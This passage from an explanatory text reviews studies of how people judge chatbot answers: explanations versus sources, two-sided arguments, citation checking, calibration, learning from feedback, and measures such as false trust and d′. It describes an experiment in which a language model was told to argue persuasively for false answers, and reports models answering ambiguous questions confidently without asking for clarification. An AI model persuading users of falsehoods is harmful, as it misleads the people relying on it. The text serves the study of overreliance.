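### Explanations compared with search results

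A reader who needs outside knowledge could skip the explanation and read the sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared reading explanations with reading sources. They used 200 claims, half true and half false, from a collection of claims that people had written using Wikipedia to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

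Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. The third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a verdict of true or false. The fourth saw a two-sided explanation, with one ChatGPT text arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the explanation given to the third group. ChatGPT had the same ten passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

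| Aid | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

The last column follows from the other two. Each claim is either true or false, so a person who misjudges a claim when ChatGPT does has reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, even if she never saw it. People with an explanation agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a difference of 22 points. People with passages agreed with 79% and 46%, a difference of 33 points.

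When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no aid, but this isn't visible in their overall accuracy. They scored 74% overall, compared with 73% for people who read passages and 59% for people with no aid. Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%. Explanations were also quicker to use than passages, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

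Giving people the explanation as well as the passages did not combine the advantages of the two. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time and took slightly longer than people with only the passages, who were right 54% of the time. These percentages are rough because each comes from around 70 judgements, with 16 people in a group and about a fifth of the verdicts wrong.

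Si and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their decisions. When people with only an explanation rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who also had the passages relied mostly on those (64%) and less on contradictions (16%).

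Search results may lack the needed evidence. The ten passages contained every necessary sentence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 80% of those claims and 68% of the rest. People who relied on the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. A participant who had both the passages and a correct explanation reported finding only a couple of tours, but judged the claim true.

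GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 78% figure is weak evidence about current chatbots. But Kim and colleagues found much the same effect on readers in a 2025 experiment, both for explanations alone and for explanations combined with sources.

### Arguments for both sides

The two-sided explanations reduced overreliance when ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, raising readers' accuracy from 35% to 56%, a statistically significant difference. But when the verdict was right, they lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Readers had to choose between two arguments and sometimes found the false one convincing.

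A false claim credited the baseball manager Joe Torre with 2,326 wins and third place on the all-time list. ChatGPT's supporting text also ranked him third, while its opposing text correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which rank is right by rereading the two texts, but she now knows which fact to look up. She would not have learned this from a one-sided explanation.

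Few readers in the experiment could look anything up that way, and they most often judged by how convincing each side was (42% of cases). In another 27%, both texts supported the same verdict. For instance, when ChatGPT argued for the false claim that only one original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* had been verified, it wrote that there was more than one prop. That clue was useful, but it came from the model's failure to argue well for a false claim, and a better writer might not give it.

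The experiment also leaves it unclear why two-sided explanations reduced overreliance. They gave readers arguments for both sides, but they also left out the single verdict that the other explanations contained. In Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, a verdict alone changed people's beliefs more than adding an explanation to it did. Some of the improvement here may therefore have come from removing the verdict, and a chatbot that gave both sides and then picked one might lose that part of the improvement.

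For the question about prices, a good opposing argument would include a second definition of inflation, and the user could check a dictionary to see which definition is usual.

### Explanations that cite evidence

An explanation can also point the reader to evidence she already has. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. A team first answered each question on its own, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and decided on a final answer.

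One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players chose nitrogen. One AI teammate reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and suggested carbon, with 93% confidence. The other suggested nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could work out that the answer was element 7, nitrogen, and ignore both percentages.

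The teams' own first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers, which would require knowing the result in advance, would have given 78%. These players knew a lot that they could check answers against, and they used it well.

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams more often gave up a wrong answer. They don't give the switching rates with and without such clues, so it is unclear whether they mean per cent or percentage points. If 50% of teams had switched without the clues, a 12% increase would bring the rate to 56%, and a 12-point increase would bring it to 62%. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show that the clues caused the switching. The AI systems wrote their own explanations, and those that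 cited clues may have been better in other ways or accompanied easier questions.

The same study tested how well 57 features of the explanations predicted whether an answer was right and whether people would choose it. Evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both. Quotation marks were the best predictor of what people chose, but only weakly predicted that the answer was right. A model can put quotation marks around anything, so readers need to check the quoted words against the question.

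A reply to the user's question about prices could do the same by pointing to the 3% she had read in the newspaper. However, the quiz players could often check from memory what a clue meant, so the result may not hold for someone who knows little about the subject.

### When the sources fail

The links that many chatbots attach to their answers don't always provide the outside evidence a user needs. A link may not work, or it may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim or that supports only a similar claim, such as one about core inflation when the answer is about headline inflation. Kim and colleagues also found that most people never open the links.

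A citation can also support only part of a sentence. For example, a model might write "Inflation fell from 8% to 3%, so prices are lower than a year ago" and link to the national statistical office. The office's page would confirm both figures, and a reader who saw them there might think she had checked the whole sentence. But the second half is wrong, because 3% inflation means that prices rose over the year.

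An audit that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025 suggests that such problems are common. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing and missing context. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. The assistants have changed since then, and news is harder for them than settled facts, so these rates may not apply to a question about last year's prices.

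*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes sources easier to check. The tool breaks a chatbot's answer and a set of research papers into separate claims, then uses a language model to match claims in the answer to claims in the papers that mean the same thing. The reader can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence. The tool also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show.

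A breakdown of this kind would quickly reveal the problems in the reply about prices. If the source were the statistical office's guide to its price index, the tool should find no match for the claim that inflation measures how expensive goods are. It should also report that the reply omits the rise in the index.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied 26 NASA scientists and engineers to see whether PaperTrail changed their behaviour. Each participant edited two drafts that a language model had written about research on Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary links to passages in the papers for the other.

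| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged, roughly | 73% | 75% |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. The differences in unchanged text and confidence could easily be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account fits this result, because editing a technical text is hard, and knowing that the text may contain errors doesn't make editing it easier. The tool also took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, and people found it harder to use.

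However, the study measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes were right. Someone who checked a correct paragraph and left it alone would look the same as someone who never checked it. PaperTrail might have helped people correct more errors with the same amount of editing, or only made them uneasy. A language model also generates PaperTrail's matches, and a match shows only that a paper makes the same claim, which could still be false.

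### Checking the answer about prices

Inflation in the United States fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023, almost the same change as in the user's country. If the chatbot's reasoning were right, US consumer prices would have fallen by about 6%. The user can check this in four steps, each of which can go wrong.

She first restates the claim, specifying its meaning, place and period: "In June 2023, the whole basket of consumer goods and services in the United States cost less than it did in June 2022." From this wording, she can see that she needs the price levels in those two months, not an inflation rate. This step fails if she doesn't know which details matter. Someone who has never heard of core inflation, for example, won't think to specify the whole basket. She can ask the chatbot what the words in her question might mean before she asks it to defend an answer.

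Then she leaves the chatbot and opens the website of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US consumer price index. Professional fact-checkers work similarly. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, researchers at Stanford University, watched fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and judge it by its content and appearance. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the organisation behind it. They reached sounder conclusions in less time. A chatbot's reply has no such organisation to look up, but a user can still leave the reply early and check it elsewhere.

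The Bureau's index stood at 296.3 in June 2022 and 305.1 in June 2023:

305.1 / 296.3 = 1.030

Prices had therefore risen by 3.0%. The user can still misread the page. The index starts from 100 in the early 1980s, so 305.1 means that prices were about three times as high as they were then, not that they had risen by 305%. She might also pick up the figure for a single month, or the one that excludes food and energy. If she searches for the index instead of going directly to the site, the search engine may show an AI-written summary above the results. If she reads only that, she is relying on another model's answer.

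Next, she asks for the strongest case against the chatbot's claim, then the strongest case against her own new conclusion. A new conversation is better for this because the model's earlier "yes" can't influence the reply. The case against the claim should include the rise in the index. The case against her conclusion might be that energy prices had fallen 16.7% over the same 12 months, which is true and which many drivers would have noticed.

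This step can make her worse off, because a model can generate arguments against a right answer as well as a wrong one. This happened to some of Si and colleagues' readers. A second model's agreement can also mislead her. In the quiz tournament, teams kept a wrong first answer in 20 of the 31 cases where one AI teammate agreed with it and the other had the right answer.

Last, she compares the two cases by looking for facts on which they conflict, and finds none. Energy got cheaper, but the whole basket got more expensive because other prices rose enough to outweigh the fall. Her restated claim was about the whole basket, so it is false. If she had compared the arguments by how convincing they sounded, a 16.7% fall might have impressed her more than a 3.0% rise.

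The comparison is harder when no official figure answers the question. If she asked why US inflation fell so quickly, the Bureau's tables would show which prices had begun rising more slowly and when. But economists disagree about how much of the fall came from higher interest rates and how much from the recovery of supply chains after the pandemic. She could confirm that the central bank raised rates and still not know whether that was the main cause.

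## Setting a degree of confidence and correcting it

A user who asks a chatbot why US inflation fell so quickly can check part of the answer and still not know whether the rest is true, so she has to decide how confident to be. Much of her confidence will come from how sure the chatbot sounds, which helps her only if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

### What the model's probabilities reveal

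A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. When it answers a multiple-choice question by writing a letter, researchers can see how much probability it gave to A, B, C and D. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared this internal confidence with the confidence people form by reading the model's explanation.

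The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 350 multiple-choice questions each, at levels from high school to professional exams. They also gave a small version of GPT-4o 336 trivia questions. The trivia questions had no lettered choices, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

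One of the study's two measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a user gives five answers 90% confidence and three are right, then gives five others 50% and two are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 20 points.

gap at 90%: 90 − 60 = 30 points

gap at 50%: 50 − 40 = 10 points

expected calibration error = (5/10) × 30 + (5/10) × 10 = 20 points, or 0.20

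Perfect calibration gives zero. The measure ignores direction, so she would also get 0.20 if she had been underconfident by the same amounts.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. The curve is drawn on a graph, but one can calculate the AUC without it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence. Suppose two right answers get 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers get 70% and 40%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, all except 60% against 70%, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ratings give 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so halving all four would leave the AUC at 0.75.

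The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored only about 0.6, so little of the information in the probabilities reached them. Their calibration error was also higher than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly due to overconfidence.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made errors unusually common. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

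### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Every question appeared with every kind of wording, regardless of the model's real confidence.

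People were less confident when the explanation expressed doubt, and more confident when it was longer. The length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers then discarded the ratings where it didn't. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings only when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" ratings only when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ratings only when it was above 75%.

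| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC of the model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of users, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

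Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. With GPT-4o, people ended up better calibrated than the model, which had been underconfident. These results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose expressions of doubt consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on them.

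Knowing when to doubt the model did not help people find the right answer. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy. With four options, someone who knows that A is probably wrong still has three to choose from. The user who asked whether prices are lower is better off, because "no" is probably right if "yes" is probably wrong.

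A model told to sound unsure may also invent reasons for doubt. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterward. In an "I am not completely sure" version of the answer, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

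An explanation should raise the user's confidence only to the extent that right answers come with better explanations than wrong ones do. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers to questions like hers are right, and that a convincing explanation appears with 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. She then checks an independent source, which agrees with 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 such answers:

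| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Convincing explanation | 8,100 | 800 | 91% |
| Convincing explanation, and the source agrees | 7,695 | 160 | 98% |
| Convincing explanation, but the source disagrees | 405 | 640 | 39% |

Reading the explanation raises her confidence from 90% to 91%. If she had checked the source without reading it, she would have ended up at 98% if the source agreed and 36% if it disagreed, so the explanation made almost no difference.

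How much each piece of evidence should change her confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, for a convincing explanation and 95/20, or almost 5, for agreement from the source. An unconvincing explanation is more informative than a convincing one in this example. It comes with 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it would lower her confidence from 90% to 82%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with "Theta", readers rated the explanations for right and wrong answers as equally good, which would put the ratio for explanations close to 1.

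The source has to be independent of the chatbot. A second chatbot trained on similar text may repeat many of the same mistakes. Suppose it agrees with 95% of the first chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Its agreement would then raise her confidence only from 91% to 92%.

Her initial confidence matters too, and she usually has to guess it. Scores on published tests suggest a range, but a test of factual recall may be a poor guide to questions about economics. If she started at 75% instead of 90%, she would end at 17% after reading a convincing explanation and then finding that the source contradicted the answer.

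The consequences of being wrong should not affect the user's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. In a survey of German-speaking ChatGPT users by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one person reported trusting the information 100% if it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% if it had to be right. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases. The stakes determine how much confidence the user needs before acting, so 80% might be plenty for a chat about prices and far too little for choosing a pension.

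### Ways of showing doubt

A system can express doubt in words, as a number, by marking the doubtful parts of its answer, or by showing several answers.

When a model expresses uncertainty in words, the phrasing affects how much people rely on its answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". A more impersonal statement that there was uncertainty had a weaker effect.

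People disagree about what a numerical confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. An answer may contain no errors if 85% is the chance that all of it is right, but it must contain some if 85% is the share that is accurate.

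Warren and colleagues then tested several displays on 5,151 people. The displays included percentages, high and low labels, confident or hesitant wording, and sources. Each person saw a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The displays had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed. The effect disappeared when people learned whether the answer was right, which is reasonable, since a confidence label only substitutes for that knowledge. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users by the same researchers, most said they checked answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources, and less by using the AI's stated confidence.

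A single number also covers the whole answer, although the chatbot's claims about interest rates may be well supported while its claims about shops are guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions using AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole response, a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

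People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without raising agreement. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, as if they were relying on the scores instead of checking for themselves. No display reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

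*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for marking doubtful passages, suggests that readers who see a few marked phrases may wrongly assume someone has checked the rest. That could explain the higher agreement in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested it there. Word probabilities are also an imperfect guide to facts. A model equally likely to write "prices fell" or "prices dropped" may give each verb a low probability even when it gives the claim itself a high one.

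Showing users several answers avoids the need for a confidence score. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then answer three questions about the content. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. When the passages conflicted, people thought the AI was less capable but answered more of the questions correctly. The researchers found that the benefit was greatest with two passages and that reading three harmed comprehension.

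The experiment used one trivia question, so "two is better than three" may not hold elsewhere. But a user can compare answers without any special display by asking again in a new conversation. Doing so would have exposed the birthday errors in Kalai and colleagues' example, where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. It works less well for a widespread misconception, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time. *SpanUQ* reports that methods that estimate uncertainty by comparing repeated answers give their lowest estimates when the model keeps making the same false claim.

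### Confident in the wrong sense

The chatbot could answer "yes" to the question about prices ten times out of ten if it always took inflation to mean the level of prices, and its internal confidence might be 95%. The user could not tell from either figure that the definition was wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models given ambiguous questions tended to pick one reading and answer with apparent confidence, and almost never asked for clarification. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered wrongly. Neither scores based on word probabilities nor scores based on agreement between repeated answers detected the problem. Asking models to state their uncertainty in words worked better for some of them.

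Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty scores in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. The scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Adding information about whether a question was ambiguous improved the predictions.

The user can make a similar correction herself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot is 95% likely to be right if it has understood the word as she meant it, and that there is a 70% chance it has. If an answer in any other sense would be wrong, her confidence should be:

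0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, or about 67%

Rewording the question so that it has only one meaning would bring this back to 95%, a bigger gain than she could get from a longer explanation.

### Learning from feedback

People usually ask the same chatbot many questions, so they might learn from experience how much to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments.

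Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They got about half of the questions right. Then they discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct.

The adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so the groups differed in how often it was right but not in how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the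 participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no feedback. In both, the last question was one that the student was very unsure about. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong. These are the shares of students who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation:

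| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference to how often they followed the advice. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times about as often as one that had been right four times (48% and 38%). The gap could be chance, so it doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive.

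Two thirds of the students (67%) let an adviser with a perfect record talk them out of a right answer they had been almost certain of, so the figure is not a success for feedback. Feedback had taught them how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to tell that this advice was wrong.

Even with feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 61% of the unsure students. Jones and colleagues estimated from people's initial confidence that only about 40% would have switched by chance. These students rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they distrusted.

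Some students in the third experiment got only a hint, "The correct answer is...", instead of a conversation. Overall, the hint persuaded 17% of the students who got it, while conversation persuaded 42%. When students got feedback, the hint's record also mattered, with 25% following it if it had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. People can learn from a source's record without conversation, but conversation makes the source much more persuasive.

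Students without feedback rejected many false claims but did not become warier of the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they had been fairly sure of their answers and the adviser disagreed, they accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

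That resistance depended on people's confidence in their own answers. Across all four experiments, the estimated advantage of true claims over false ones was about 17 percentage points when people started out 90% confident, but only about one point when they started out 50% confident. Confidence alone is a poor guide, though, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is sure that lower inflation means lower prices may resist a chatbot that correctly tells her it doesn't.

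The fourth experiment compared human advisers with AI ones, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. The participants were 263 adults from an online platform, all of whom received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with the adviser's assigned answer 83% of the time with the AI and 65% with humans. When the AI disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. This rose only to 90% after a perfect record, a difference that could be chance, and fell to 55% when the AI had been wrong half the time. Trust in the AI therefore started high, and feedback mostly reduced it.

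Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes makes some sense. A model that is right 95% of the time gives four right answers in a row 81% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so 41% of the time, so four right answers do little to distinguish them. But a model that is right 80% of the time gives four wrong answers in a row less than 0.2% of the time, so a user who sees this should abandon the 80% estimate.

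The experiments probably exaggerate some effects. The adviser was instructed to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually makes mistakes without being told to and may back down when challenged. All the evidence on missing feedback comes from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. They had five short conversations in one session, with no outside sources and no reward for accuracy. In the first experiment, conversations lasted just over a minute on average. Someone who uses a chatbot for months, or has money at stake, might notice more.

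Everyday feedback is often worse than it was in the experiments. The user can check last year's prices in a few minutes, but may wait years to find out whether advice about a career or a pension was good, and the result will also depend on many other things. Some historical and political questions are never settled. People are most likely to ask about such things when they are unsure, and in the experiments unsure people were the easiest to persuade.

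Finding out about errors doesn't always lower people's trust. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 49% of users said that false answers had not affected their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. These figures are self-reported, and unchanged trust could be sensible in someone who was sceptical from the start. A few respondents seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a false answer.

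The user can create her own feedback by writing down how sure she is of each answer before she checks it, then comparing her confidence with the results. Suppose she was 90% sure of each of ten answers and only six were right. If 90% were the true rate, six or fewer would be right only about once in 80 times, so she should lower her confidence in similar answers. Eight right answers would be weak evidence that she was overconfident, because a true rate of 90% would produce eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. She should keep separate records for different kinds of question, since a chatbot that is reliable on definitions may be much less reliable at explaining why inflation fell.

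## Testing whether an explanation improves judgement

A user who records her own judgements learns how well she judges one chatbot, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether a kind of explanation helps people in general. They ask groups of people to judge answers already known to be right or wrong, and show each group a different kind of explanation or none. The results are easy to misread because the same judgements can make an explanation look helpful or harmful, depending on how the researchers score them.

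*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares four kinds of explanation with no explanation. It reports enough figures to redo much of the analysis, and doing so changes some of the conclusions.

### A worked case

The researchers took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered them. The participants were 125 high school graduates from an online platform. The researchers chose them because they should know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, under one of five conditions with 25 people in each:

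- the answer only
- the answer with the reasoning trace that R1 had written
- the answer with a summary of that trace by GPT-4o mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, much like those Si and colleagues tested on claims from Wikipedia

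One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer was right. In the trace, R1 worked the integral out in full and rechecked its main rule. The summary replaced most of the working with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader could not check it. The reasons against the answer were slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, and they identified no actual error because there was none.

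| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |

### How the measure changes the verdict

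The last column is the measure in the paper's title. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

With the trace, people accepted 129 answers, of which 54 were wrong, so false trust was 41.9%.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. In the same set of judgements, people who saw one-sided explanations accepted the most wrong answers, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The first group accepted a few more wrong answers than the second but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

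False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, false trust with no explanation would have been 9% instead of 47%. The share of wrong answers doesn't affect the two acceptance rates, because one is calculated only from correct answers and the other only from wrong ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes the same point about this kind of rate for models' judgements.

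The gap between the two acceptance rates measures discrimination, but the same gap can mean different things for someone who accepts half of all answers and someone who accepts nearly all of them. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that a reader accepts every answer that seems more convincing than some threshold. It also assumes that how convincing the answers seem follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The two curves overlap, but right answers seem more convincing on average.

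Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero if the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative value means that the reader leans towards accepting. Both follow from the acceptance rates:

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

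c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the trace, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(54%) is 0.10, which gives a d′ of 0.57 and a c of −0.39.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |
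| Reasoning summary | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |

All of these sensitivities are low. At a d′ of 0.57, someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would judge about 61% of them correctly. But people had a higher d′ with every kind of explanation than with no explanation, and the highest with the trace. The trace and the two-sided explanation differed mainly in bias. People with the trace were more willing to accept answers, while people with the two-sided explanation were no more biased than people with no explanation.

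People with the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people with no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and claims that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with the summary accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people with no explanation, although the paper claims that this happened only with two-sided explanations.

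These values of d′ pool the judgements of everyone in a condition. Calculating d′ for each person is difficult with only four right and four wrong answers, because someone who accepts all four right ones has a rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5/5, or 90%. With eight answers, the highest possible d′ is then about 2.6, and one changed judgement can change a person's score a lot.

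### How much could be chance

The published percentages fit 24 people, not 25, in the answer-only and two-sided conditions. That makes 96 judgements of wrong answers in each of those conditions and 100 in each of the others. People accepted 7.3 points fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with none. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.542 × 0.458/96 + 0.469 × 0.531/96) = 0.072, or 7.2 points

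The difference is about one standard error. If two-sided explanations had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about three times in ten.

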